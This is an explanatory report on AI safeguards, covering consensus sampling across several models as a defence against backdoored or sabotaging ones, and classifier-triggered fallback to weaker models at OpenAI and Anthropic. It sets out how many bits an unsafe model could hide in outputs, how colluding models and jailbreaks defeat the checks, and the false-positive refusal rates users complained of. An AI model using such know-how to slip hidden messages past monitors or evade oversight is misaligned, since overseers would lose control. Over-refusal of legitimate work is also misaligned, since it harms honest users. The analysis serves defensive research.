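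The proof does not depend on what makes an output unsafe, so it covers dangers that nobody has thought of, as long as the sound models rarely produce them. It also holds for any behaviour of the remaining models, including deliberate sabotage. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case ratio of its risk to that of *s* sound models. Their framework leaves out harms that appear only across many outputs, such as unequal treatment of different groups.

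The bound multiplies the sound models' risk, so it is useful only if that risk is already tiny. Kalai gives jailbreaks as a case where it isn't. If jailbreaks succeed against today's models perhaps 5% of the time, a factor of ten makes the guarantee nearly useless. For the 20-bit message, by contrast, five draws give a bound of about five in a million.

The method can also make unsafe outputs more likely when the assumption about *s* is wrong. Suppose that model 2 in the example behaves like model 3, so two of the three models produce U 80% of the time. A randomly chosen model's output would be unsafe 53% of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 returns U 66% of the time, because most of the models now usually produce U. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have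 to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

### How much can leak

The same argument limits how much information an unsafe model can hide in the output. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm's output has the same distribution as that of a procedure that draws *R* outputs from the safe models alone, then returns one of them or abstains. The unsafe models affect only which of these *R* + 1 options is chosen, so they can convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits with five draws.

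The limit applies to each response, so leaks can add up over repeated use. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 100 responses at five draws each. This limit may be acceptable for a system that answers a few important questions, but it offers little protection for one that answers thousands of requests an hour.

### Images and copied works

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for preventing copyright infringement. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If a protected work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half could reproduce it only by coincidence. Their basic method gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which corresponds to consensus sampling with two models and s = 1. Both methods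 rely on a model that is very unlikely to produce the unwanted output.

Vyas and colleagues tested a related version on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added many copies of two other images, which stood in for copyrighted works. They trained one image generator on all the data and two others on separate halves, with one of the duplicated images in each half. The system drew an image from the first generator and compared the probability that all three generators assigned to it. If the first generator's probability was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times either of the others, the system drew again. This rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting system was a copy.

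Even with a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰, the threshold cleanly separated two groups of ratios, and every image in the higher group was a copy. The theorem alone gives a much weaker guarantee, which is that the chance of a copy is at most about 2⁵⁰¹ times the chance that a model without access to the image would produce it. Vyas and colleagues estimate that this limit is still far below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ for an exact copy, but the estimate doesn't cover images that merely resemble the original.

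Consensus sampling could also be applied to images. Kalai and colleagues point out that some models generate images token by token, so their probabilities can be computed as they are for text. Suppose two safe image models were identical and a third shared no outputs with them. With s = 2, each draw would have a 50% chance of acceptance, and the algorithm would abstain 3% of the time with five draws and 0.1% with ten. Separately trained models would agree less, so the algorithm would abstain more often.

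### Sound models may have little in common

The overlap of two models on a prompt is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. For more than two models, the sum uses the smallest probability that any of them gives each output.

If more than half the models are sound, overlap also limits abstention. Take the k − s + 1 sound models that overlap most, and let *D* be their overlap. Only s − 1 models lie outside this group, so at least one of the *s* smallest probabilities of any output must come from inside it. The *s*-th smallest probability is therefore at least as large as the smallest one within the group. The mean of the *s* smallest is at least 1/*s* of that, and adding up over all outputs gives an acceptance chance of at least D/s per draw. Hence

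abstention ≤ (1 − D/s)ᴿ

In the worked example, the two sound models have an overlap of 0.95, and the bound is 4.0%, compared with an actual rate of 1.4%. With an overlap of 0.2, the bound for five draws is 59%, and the operator would need 29 draws to bring it below 5%.

Overlap tends to fall as outputs get longer. Suppose two sound models write the same text except for a series of small, independent choices, such as "but" or "however", where one model picks the first option 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. The overlap is 80% with one such choice, 53% with ten, and 4.4% with a hundred. If a third model shares nothing with either of them, the method abstains about 90% of the time when it uses five draws on the hundred-choice text. Reducing this to 5% takes about 135 draws. The limit on leaked information then rises only from 2.6 to 7.1 bits, but the risk bound becomes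 27 times as high. An operator could accept that increase if the danger were one in a billion, but not if it were one in a thousand.

The overlap can fall more slowly in practice, because a language model continues in the style of what it has already written. If both models stick with whichever word they chose first, the overlap stays at 80% for a text of any length. Kalai and colleagues make this point but still expect low overlap between independently trained models on long texts.

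Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of a collection of web text and measured how much each pair's outputs overlapped, one token at a time. Their figures correspond to an overlap of roughly 70% per token for models with 125 million parameters and 85% for models with 350 million. Even 85% per token would leave little overlap over a page if the differences accumulated.

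An operator can measure overlap before relying on the method. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, study how to estimate the total variation distance between two language models, which is 1 minus their overlap. If each model's exact probabilities are available, the operator can draw texts from an even mix of the two models, divide the absolute difference between each text's two probabilities by their sum, and average the results. A few hundred texts give the distance for one prompt to within about five percentage points, however long the texts are.

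In practice, the probabilities computed for a model's outputs are not exact. Price and colleagues sent the same text to a model repeatedly and got slightly different probabilities, partly because the server was processing other requests at the same time. These errors build up over a text. If each token's probability is off by a random 1%, the probability of a 1,000-token text is typically off by about 30%. The errors also change the acceptance probabilities in consensus sampling, so the proof holds only approximately.

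A more basic problem is that the probability of an output is sometimes impractical to compute. Vyas and colleagues could not compute it for a finished image, because their generators can reach the same image by many sequences of steps, so they compared the probabilities of whole sequences instead. The same problem arises for a language model that writes out long private reasoning before its answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which is far too much to compute.

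### Ways to increase overlap

Models' outputs are more likely to overlap when the form of the answer leaves little choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. A request for a formula may have only one or two reasonable answers, so sound models are likely to agree on them even if they would write very different essays.

For freer text, they propose steering the models towards a shared standard distribution of outputs, which they call canonical. This distribution could come from a small model that is too weak to plant flaws that are hard to detect. Larger models would give the small model hints and perhaps judge whether its final answer is valid. The hints have to be short because they could also carry a hidden message. Developers could also train large models to stay close to the small one while meeting a quality standard.

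These proposals give up some of what makes a strong model useful. If only one of three models can prove a theorem, its correct proofs will almost never be accepted. Kalai and colleagues consider using the small model's distribution restricted to valid proofs, but acknowledge that the small model would be unlikely to find one on its own. They accept this kind of loss because a model that gives unusually brilliant answers could also be the malicious one.

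The operator can also relax the test by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ and capping the result at 1. This reduces abstention, but it also raises the risk bound by a factor of 2ᴸ and lets up to *L* more bits leak. Kalai and colleagues defend this by arguing that an attacker who can't see the sound models' probabilities will probably do much less damage than the worst case allows. That may be true of an outside attacker, but it is less plausible for a model that resembles the sound ones and could predict their probabilities.

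### Returning a rejected output instead of abstaining

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, first appeared in December 2025 and never abstains. It works like consensus sampling for the first *R* draws but records the rejected outputs. If it rejects all *R*, it shortlists up to *s* outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the output with the highest total.

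That last step can pick the wrong output. In the worked example, k − s is 1, so the algorithm returns the shortlisted output to which any single model gives the highest probability. That probability is 0.5 for A, 0.549 for B and 0.8 for U, so the algorithm returns U whenever U is on the shortlist of two. U is on the shortlist if at least four of the five rejected outputs were U, which has a 39% chance after five rejections. The total risk rises from 0.17% to about 0.70%, above the 0.5% limit that consensus sampling guarantees.

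Cui and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the risk can exceed the original limit by

(1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where Z is the chance of acceptance per draw and ρ is the chance that the final step returns an unsafe output. They treat this extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks exponentially as *R* grows. But if the models overlap so little that Z is 0.001, then even with 33 draws the algorithm reaches the final step 97% of the time. The extra term is negligible only when consensus sampling would rarely have abstained anyway.

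Their experiments used three Qwen models' probabilities on two sets of harmful requests for the sound models, and altered those probabilities to simulate the unsafe models. They ran each test 8,000 times and recorded whether the final answer came from a sound model. The shares of unsafe models' answers given below are what remains after subtracting the sound models' answers and the abstentions.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a sound model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
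|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version answers every request, and a smaller share of its answers comes from unsafe models. When fewer than half the models were unsafe, they produced 17% of its answers, compared with 28% of the answers that consensus sampling gave. But as a share of all requests, answers from unsafe models more than doubled, from 7.8% with consensus sampling to 17.1% with the reliable version. The share of all requests matters more if one bad answer can do serious damage.

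Neither comparison directly tests the original guarantee, because the experiments recorded which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was harmful. Consensus sampling is designed to accept an unsafe model's output when the safe models could well have written the same output.

Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise that halves the added risk by flipping a coin after *R* rejections to decide whether to abstain or return a rejected output. In another addition, if someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability for similar requests. This feedback step picked out unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in their tests. For commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, they suggest having each model score the candidate outputs instead. Both the feedback and the scores depend on a person or model recognising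 a bad output, so neither helps against the undetectable flaws that consensus sampling was designed for.

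## Fallback to weaker models at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used replacement in public products. When a classifier flags a request or an answer as dangerous, a weaker model from the same company responds instead. This method relies on the classifier to recognise danger and, unlike consensus sampling, doesn't require comparing probabilities.

Both companies built their systems mainly to guard against misuse, such as someone using a capable model to break into computers or develop a biological weapon.

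### OpenAI's Codex in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule it out.

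The safeguard worked as follows:

1. A fast classifier decided whether a prompt or an output concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content.
2. Content on that subject went to a second, slower model, which sorted it by risk. Much of it was dual-use, meaning that it could help either a defender or an attacker. The second model separated low-risk dual-use content from high-risk dual-use content and from plainly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords.
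3. The system sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity, and counted the flags against the user's account.
4. Depending on the record, OpenAI could warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or ban it.

At first, OpenAI largely rerouted whole accounts. In *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, it told people with affected accounts that they could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. OpenAI had a reason to look at whole accounts, because a serious cyberattack is a long campaign and a single request reveals little about it. But a flagged user could then get the weaker model even for work unrelated to security. By April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the system rerouted individual suspicious requests,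 though repeated flags could still send everything from an account to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. It caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the responses that experts had labelled as high-risk or harmful. Of the content it flagged, 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses were correctly flagged. The rest were false positives, which OpenAI accepted in order to miss fewer dangerous prompts and responses. In 2,151 hours of searching, outside testers still found 132 prompts or outputs that the model should have flagged but didn't.

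Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher than on the test cases, because most ordinary requests are easier to judge, or lower, because dangerous requests are much rarer. Suppose one cybersecurity prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checker flags 80% of dangerous prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, a precision of 7%. OpenAI did not say how often rerouting happened, only that it expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected.

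### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

At launch, the classifiers checked for attempts to exploit software weaknesses and for other offensive cybersecurity work. They flagged most requests about biology and chemistry. They also checked for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

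Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how fallback works in the company's apps. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a web page can cause a flag even if the user typed nothing suspicious. After a flag, the system reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

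The fallback is optional for companies that build their own products on Claude's API, the interface their software uses to send requests. Without the fallback, a flagged request returns a refusal.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate would have varied widely between users. Someone who only asked for help with spreadsheets would hardly ever have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one in most working sessions.

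### Why the replacement is a weaker model

Suppose someone asks for a working program that breaks into a particular system, and Fable 5 can write one. A resample from Fable 5 would probably also be a working program, because the chance *b* of a bad output is close to 1 on such a request. Resampling also leaves the request unchanged, so a classifier that flagged the request the first time will usually flag it again.

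Anthropic says it is worried about "uplift", meaning help in causing serious harm beyond what a person could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. A weaker model can answer to the best of its ability and still provide less uplift. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. The fallback model can be strong at other tasks, as long as it is weak enough at the dangerous one.

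Refusing every flagged request would be safer still, but it would turn away many honest users, because the same request can come from an honest or a malicious person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to attack a system that runs it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. With a fallback, the system doesn't have to determine who is asking. Honest users still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one, and malicious users get less help than the stronger model could have given.

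How well this works depends on *w*, here the chance that the fallback gives dangerous help on a flagged request. Anthropic published a test in which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. But the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the result does not show how much Opus 4.8 would have helped. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may refuse, so *w* should be lower than the model's abilities alone would suggest.

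### When the flag comes partway through an answer

Most chat programs stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A classifier may therefore flag an answer after the user has read the first few paragraphs.

In that case, the system keeps the partial answer and the weaker model continues it. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), a guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace write that "[n]othing streamed is ever discarded." A marker in the response shows where the weaker model took over. The weaker model sees the text written so far, but not the first model's private reasoning or any unfinished instruction to a tool, such as a half-written search command.

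Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different procedure for answers that are not streamed. The user has seen nothing yet, so the system drops the partial answer, and the weaker model works from the request alone. The system does the same when a streamed answer is flagged before its first word.

Replacement gives less protection when the answer is streamed, because only the version without streaming replaces the whole answer. If the first half of a streamed answer contained something dangerous, the user already has it, and removing it from the screen would not help much. The weaker model also continues from an opening that it might not have been able to write itself, so its continuation could be more dangerous than a fresh answer. Anything the first model hid in the opening also stays there.

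Anthropic's system keeps all the text that has reached the user. C-SafeGen, which resamples one claim at a time, also keeps the opening but removes the flagged claim before continuing.

### The rest of the conversation

After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model. The flagged request remains in the conversation, so Fable 5 would have to process it again on every turn, which would probably trigger the classifier each time. App users can switch back to Fable 5 manually, but the flagged request may cause another fallback.

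In the API, the system keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over, and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. This avoids running a model that would most likely be blocked. The system identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the text, and doesn't store the text itself for this purpose.

It also means that a false positive can replace more answers. In the first section's calculation, a flag replaced one output. Here, a flag on the fifth request of a 20-request conversation can replace 16 answers. If 5% of sessions include a fallback and it comes halfway through on average, the weaker model writes about 2.5% of all answers. The true share could be higher, because longer sessions are more likely to be flagged.

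When software runs several agents at once, only the flagged agent moves to the weaker model, and the others stay on Fable 5. Developers have to request the fallback in every API call, including calls that one agent makes to another. If a flagged call doesn't include this request, the API returns a refusal and reports it as a normal response, not an error, so a company that monitors only its error rate would miss these refusals.

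If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has used up their allowance for it, the API returns the refusal. Anthropic therefore tells customers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect.

### Which model takes over now

Anthropic has since released more models and now chooses the fallback model by subject. The table combines the arrangement for Fable models with the one for Opus models, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

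| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No answer |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No answer |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | No answer |

Opus 5 is a fallback for biology but needs its own fallback for cybersecurity. Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to new biological dangers, so Anthropic lets it answer biology questions under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is better at biology than Opus 5 and has classifiers much like those of Fable 5. A developer therefore has to assess separately for each danger whether a model can serve as a fallback, rather than rely on the model's overall strength.

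The column on building language models covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing chips for machine learning or the infrastructure for training a model on many computers. Anthropic justifies this category on commercial grounds in its developer documentation, saying that such requests could help competitors build AI models. Ordinary programming and most machine learning work should not trigger it.

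The last column shows a change from replacement to abstention. At launch, Anthropic said it would send requests flagged as distillation to Opus 4.8. The system now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning and offers no fallback. One possible reason is that the older model's reasoning would also be useful to a competitor.

API customers can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose. The system tries the named models in order, and if all of them decline, the customer gets the last refusal.

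As models become more capable, a developer that relies on fallbacks must also either keep an older model running or find a newer one that is weak enough in the relevant subjects. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, users complained that they had lost both models of the February system around the beginning of June 2026.

### What a fallback costs the user

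Changing models partway through a long conversation is normally expensive. A provider stores the results of processing the earlier text in a cache, and reading from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price. A new model cannot use the old model's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation and store the results, at 125% or 200% of the normal price. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the customer would pay for the equivalent of at least 125,000 tokens. After a fallback, Anthropic refunds the difference between this price and the price of reading from the cache, so the customer pays for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens.

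When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for them if the flag concerns biology, the development of language models, or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it concerns cybersecurity. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the subject.

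Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies to the subjects where false positives are rarest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. Honest users pay the charge too, so a virologist who sends 50,000 tokens of new material to Fable 5.2 and gets an immediate block would pay 40 cents for the attempt and then pay again for the answer from Opus 5.

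### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI no longer relies on automatic rerouting in the same way. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a system that holds a suspicious request or response while it runs a further check. If the check finds the answer safe, the user gets the original model's answer after a delay. Otherwise, the user gets no answer. During the wait, Codex may let the user choose to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says Codex won't use this control to switch models silently.

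With this arrangement, a false positive that the second check corrects delays the answer but doesn't reduce its quality. However, a request that fails the second check gets no replacement answer. After many risky requests from one account, the extra checks can also apply to everything that account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

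GPT-6 Astra has similar safeguards for its actions as an agent. A flag can slow, pause or stop a task, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that these safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

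For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI uses errors and suspensions in the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the model. A company that serves many people can attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can suspend only that user. Without identifiers, the whole company may lose access. For customers with agreements that OpenAI will not keep their data, OpenAI can also block individual requests.

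OpenAI has also improved the earlier stages of its safeguards, so fewer dangerous outputs reach later stages. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. It then trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Notebookcheck reports that Astra refused 91.5% of known jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

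### Exemptions for verified users

Both companies let some customers avoid the safeguards by showing who they are and what they do. This reduces false positives without making the classifier more lenient for everyone else.

In February, individual Codex users could verify their identity on a website, and businesses could ask OpenAI to give a whole team access. OpenAI still monitored verified users and could withdraw access from those who often asked for harmful actions. OpenAI's current scheme has two levels. Approval for the first, Daybreak Blue, covers a particular person or service, organisation and model. The second, Daybreak Red, gives access to specialist models and requires a separate approval.

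Organisations can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions in the relevant field. The programmes cover only some models. For example, the cybersecurity programme offers Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but not Opus 5.5.

OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious person might pass the verification checks, and that someone it has banned might return under another name. Verification can also wrongly exclude honest people who can't easily prove what they do. For example, Anthropic's life sciences programme is for organisations, so a scientist working alone may have no way to qualify.

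### Complaints and the companies' changes

The first complaints about Codex were as much about the lack of notice as about the rerouting itself. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user posted a log from February 12, 2026 that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. One commenter said the rerouting had come back even after identity verification. On OpenAI's forum, in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused the company of locking people out because of false alarms about cybersecurity.

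OpenAI's account largely confirms the complaint about notices. According to its help page, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, and other versions would follow within days. Until then, most users could only find out from the logs. Someone who doesn't know about a fallback may blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes, and has no reason to report a false positive or apply for an exemption. However, a notice also tells a malicious user that the classifier has reacted. Both companies now notify users anyway, and Anthropic did so from Fable 5's first day.

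The false positive rate is harder to judge. Vaughan counted dozens of reports on the public page where Codex users record problems. These reports show that harmless work triggered the classifier, but the rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many affected users didn't report it. The complaints are plausible because OpenAI's classifier had low precision on difficult cases.

Anthropic admitted from the start that Fable 5's classifiers would catch harmless requests. It argued that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Customers still objected. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

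Anthropic has made two large changes since then. In August, it retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with new cybersecurity safeguards and promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session (*Made with Fable 5.1*).

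Part of the second improvement comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in software, a task that Fable 5 had to pass to Opus 4.8, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. These requests are no longer flagged because Anthropic now permits them, not because the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The announcement also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all interventions in another. Both can be true only if correct flags fell by the same proportion or were too rare to matter.

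Neither percentage shows whether the classifiers now miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include the share it catches. A classifier can reduce false positives just by flagging less, so an outsider would need both the false positive figures and the share caught to know how much of the change is a real improvement.

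The companies also define false positives differently than a user might. In describing how it tunes its biology classifier, Anthropic counts a flag as false if the request falls outside the subjects it means to restrict, which include virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules. It would therefore count a flag on a vaccine researcher's question about a virus as correct, even if the researcher's purpose is harmless. The August update changed little for these users, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

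## Measuring a system in which a second model answers some questions

A fallback makes it harder to tell how good a model is. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several organisations ran standard tests on it, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers they received.

The switch was easy to miss because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Testers who used the API without requesting the fallback got a refusal instead. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and so looks the same as a real failure. The software now records which model wrote each answer.

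### Three ways to score one run

A tester can count the fallback model's answers as if they were the first model's, which gives a blended score. The tester can instead count every block as a failure, or score only the tasks that the first model completed alone.

The choice can matter a lot. In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, the test with the most diversions, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the first two scores for this test and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The other figures in the table are derived from those scores.

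| What counts | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, including the fallback's | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | 227 of 267 (85.0%) |
| All tasks, with blocks as failures | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | 211 of 267 (79.0%) |
| Untouched tasks only | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Diverted tasks only | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |

So one run on SRE Bench supports a score of 11%, 23% or 42%. If *d* is the share of diverted tasks, *u* the success rate on untouched tasks and *v* the success rate on diverted ones, the three scores are

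blended = (1 − d)u + dv

blocks as failures = (1 − d)u

untouched only = u

The first two scores differ by *dv*, the fallback's contribution, so a tester who publishes both scores and *d* lets readers calculate everything else.

The formulas treat each task as the work of one model, which is accurate for exam questions but less accurate for agents. If the switch comes partway through a long task, the first model may have done most of the work, and counting the task as a failure ignores that work.

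### The June results

| Test | Blended | Blocks as failures | Untouched only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 | not published | not published |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | not published |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% | not published |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 22.0% | not published | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis (2026), which had access to Fable 5 before its release, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Anthropic reported a lower figure, under 5%, but it was counting sessions of ordinary use, and the index contains many science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests office work.

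Fable 5's blended score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the diverted questions as on the whole exam, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5 would then still have come first if blocked questions had counted as failures, but by a much smaller margin.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched on the fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. It gives the overall score as 75.15%, 0.01 points above The Batch's figure. The scores that count blocks as failures come from The Batch. By that measure, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

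If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they also show roughly how many questions the system diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the gap of 37.6 points, so it received at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly on its own, so at most 44.4% were diverted. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions that were not diverted, and its score of 55.56% mostly reflects how often the classifiers stepped in rather than its knowledge of science.

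### How an average hides the loss

An average dilutes a loss in one subject. If a model loses 38 points on one of 20 equally weighted tests, its average falls by 1.9 points. The overall score on the Vals Index fell by just 0.22 points, so someone who saw only that score would conclude that the blocks had almost no effect.

Here the index fell by much less than that. The GPQA Diamond score fell by 37.6 points while the index fell by no more than 0.22, so the test can make up at most 0.6% of the index and probably isn't in it at all. The index can be a fair guide for a law firm or a bank, but a chemist needs the chemistry score.

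### Diverted tasks differ in kind

Comparing the success rates on untouched and diverted tasks does not isolate the effect of the fallback, because the classifiers divert tasks by subject and the diverted ones may be harder or easier than the rest. On SRE Bench, the rates are 41.8% for untouched tasks and 16.4% for diverted ones, but that gap combines the difference between the models with any difference in difficulty between the tasks.

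*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with more than 250 industry experts, shows how little such a comparison can establish. Claude Code passed 22.0% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 15.8% with Opus 4.8, while OpenAI's Codex passed 24.0% with GPT-5.5. The Batch reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that were not diverted to Opus 4.8, and that the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%.

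These rates give a combined 22.0% only if the system diverted about 15% of the tasks. The Batch also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35%, but diverting that many would give a combined rate of 21.0%, so the 35% may count something else. The public version of the exam has about 150 tasks, so the system would have diverted about 23. In a group that small, the 5-point gap between untouched and diverted tasks amounts to a single task and could easily be chance.

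A third model can help separate the two effects, because its success rate shows whether the diverted tasks are harder in general. The Batch compares Fable 5's 22.8% with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. If the 23.8% covers the same untouched tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 25% of the diverted ones to reach 24.0% overall. In that case, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, though the small numbers make this weak evidence too.

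Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran Fable 5 on eight medical and biological tests through the API. To their surprise, Opus 4.8 never took over from Fable 5, probably because they had not requested the fallback. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the system refused 222 questions and Fable 5 got 1,015 right, which is 79.7% of all the questions but 96.6% of those it answered. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%.

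Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 is at least as accurate as the other models when it answers. But the 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while the 95.0% covers all 1,273. The refused questions were not a random sample, since 92.3% of them were on basic science from the first part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions.

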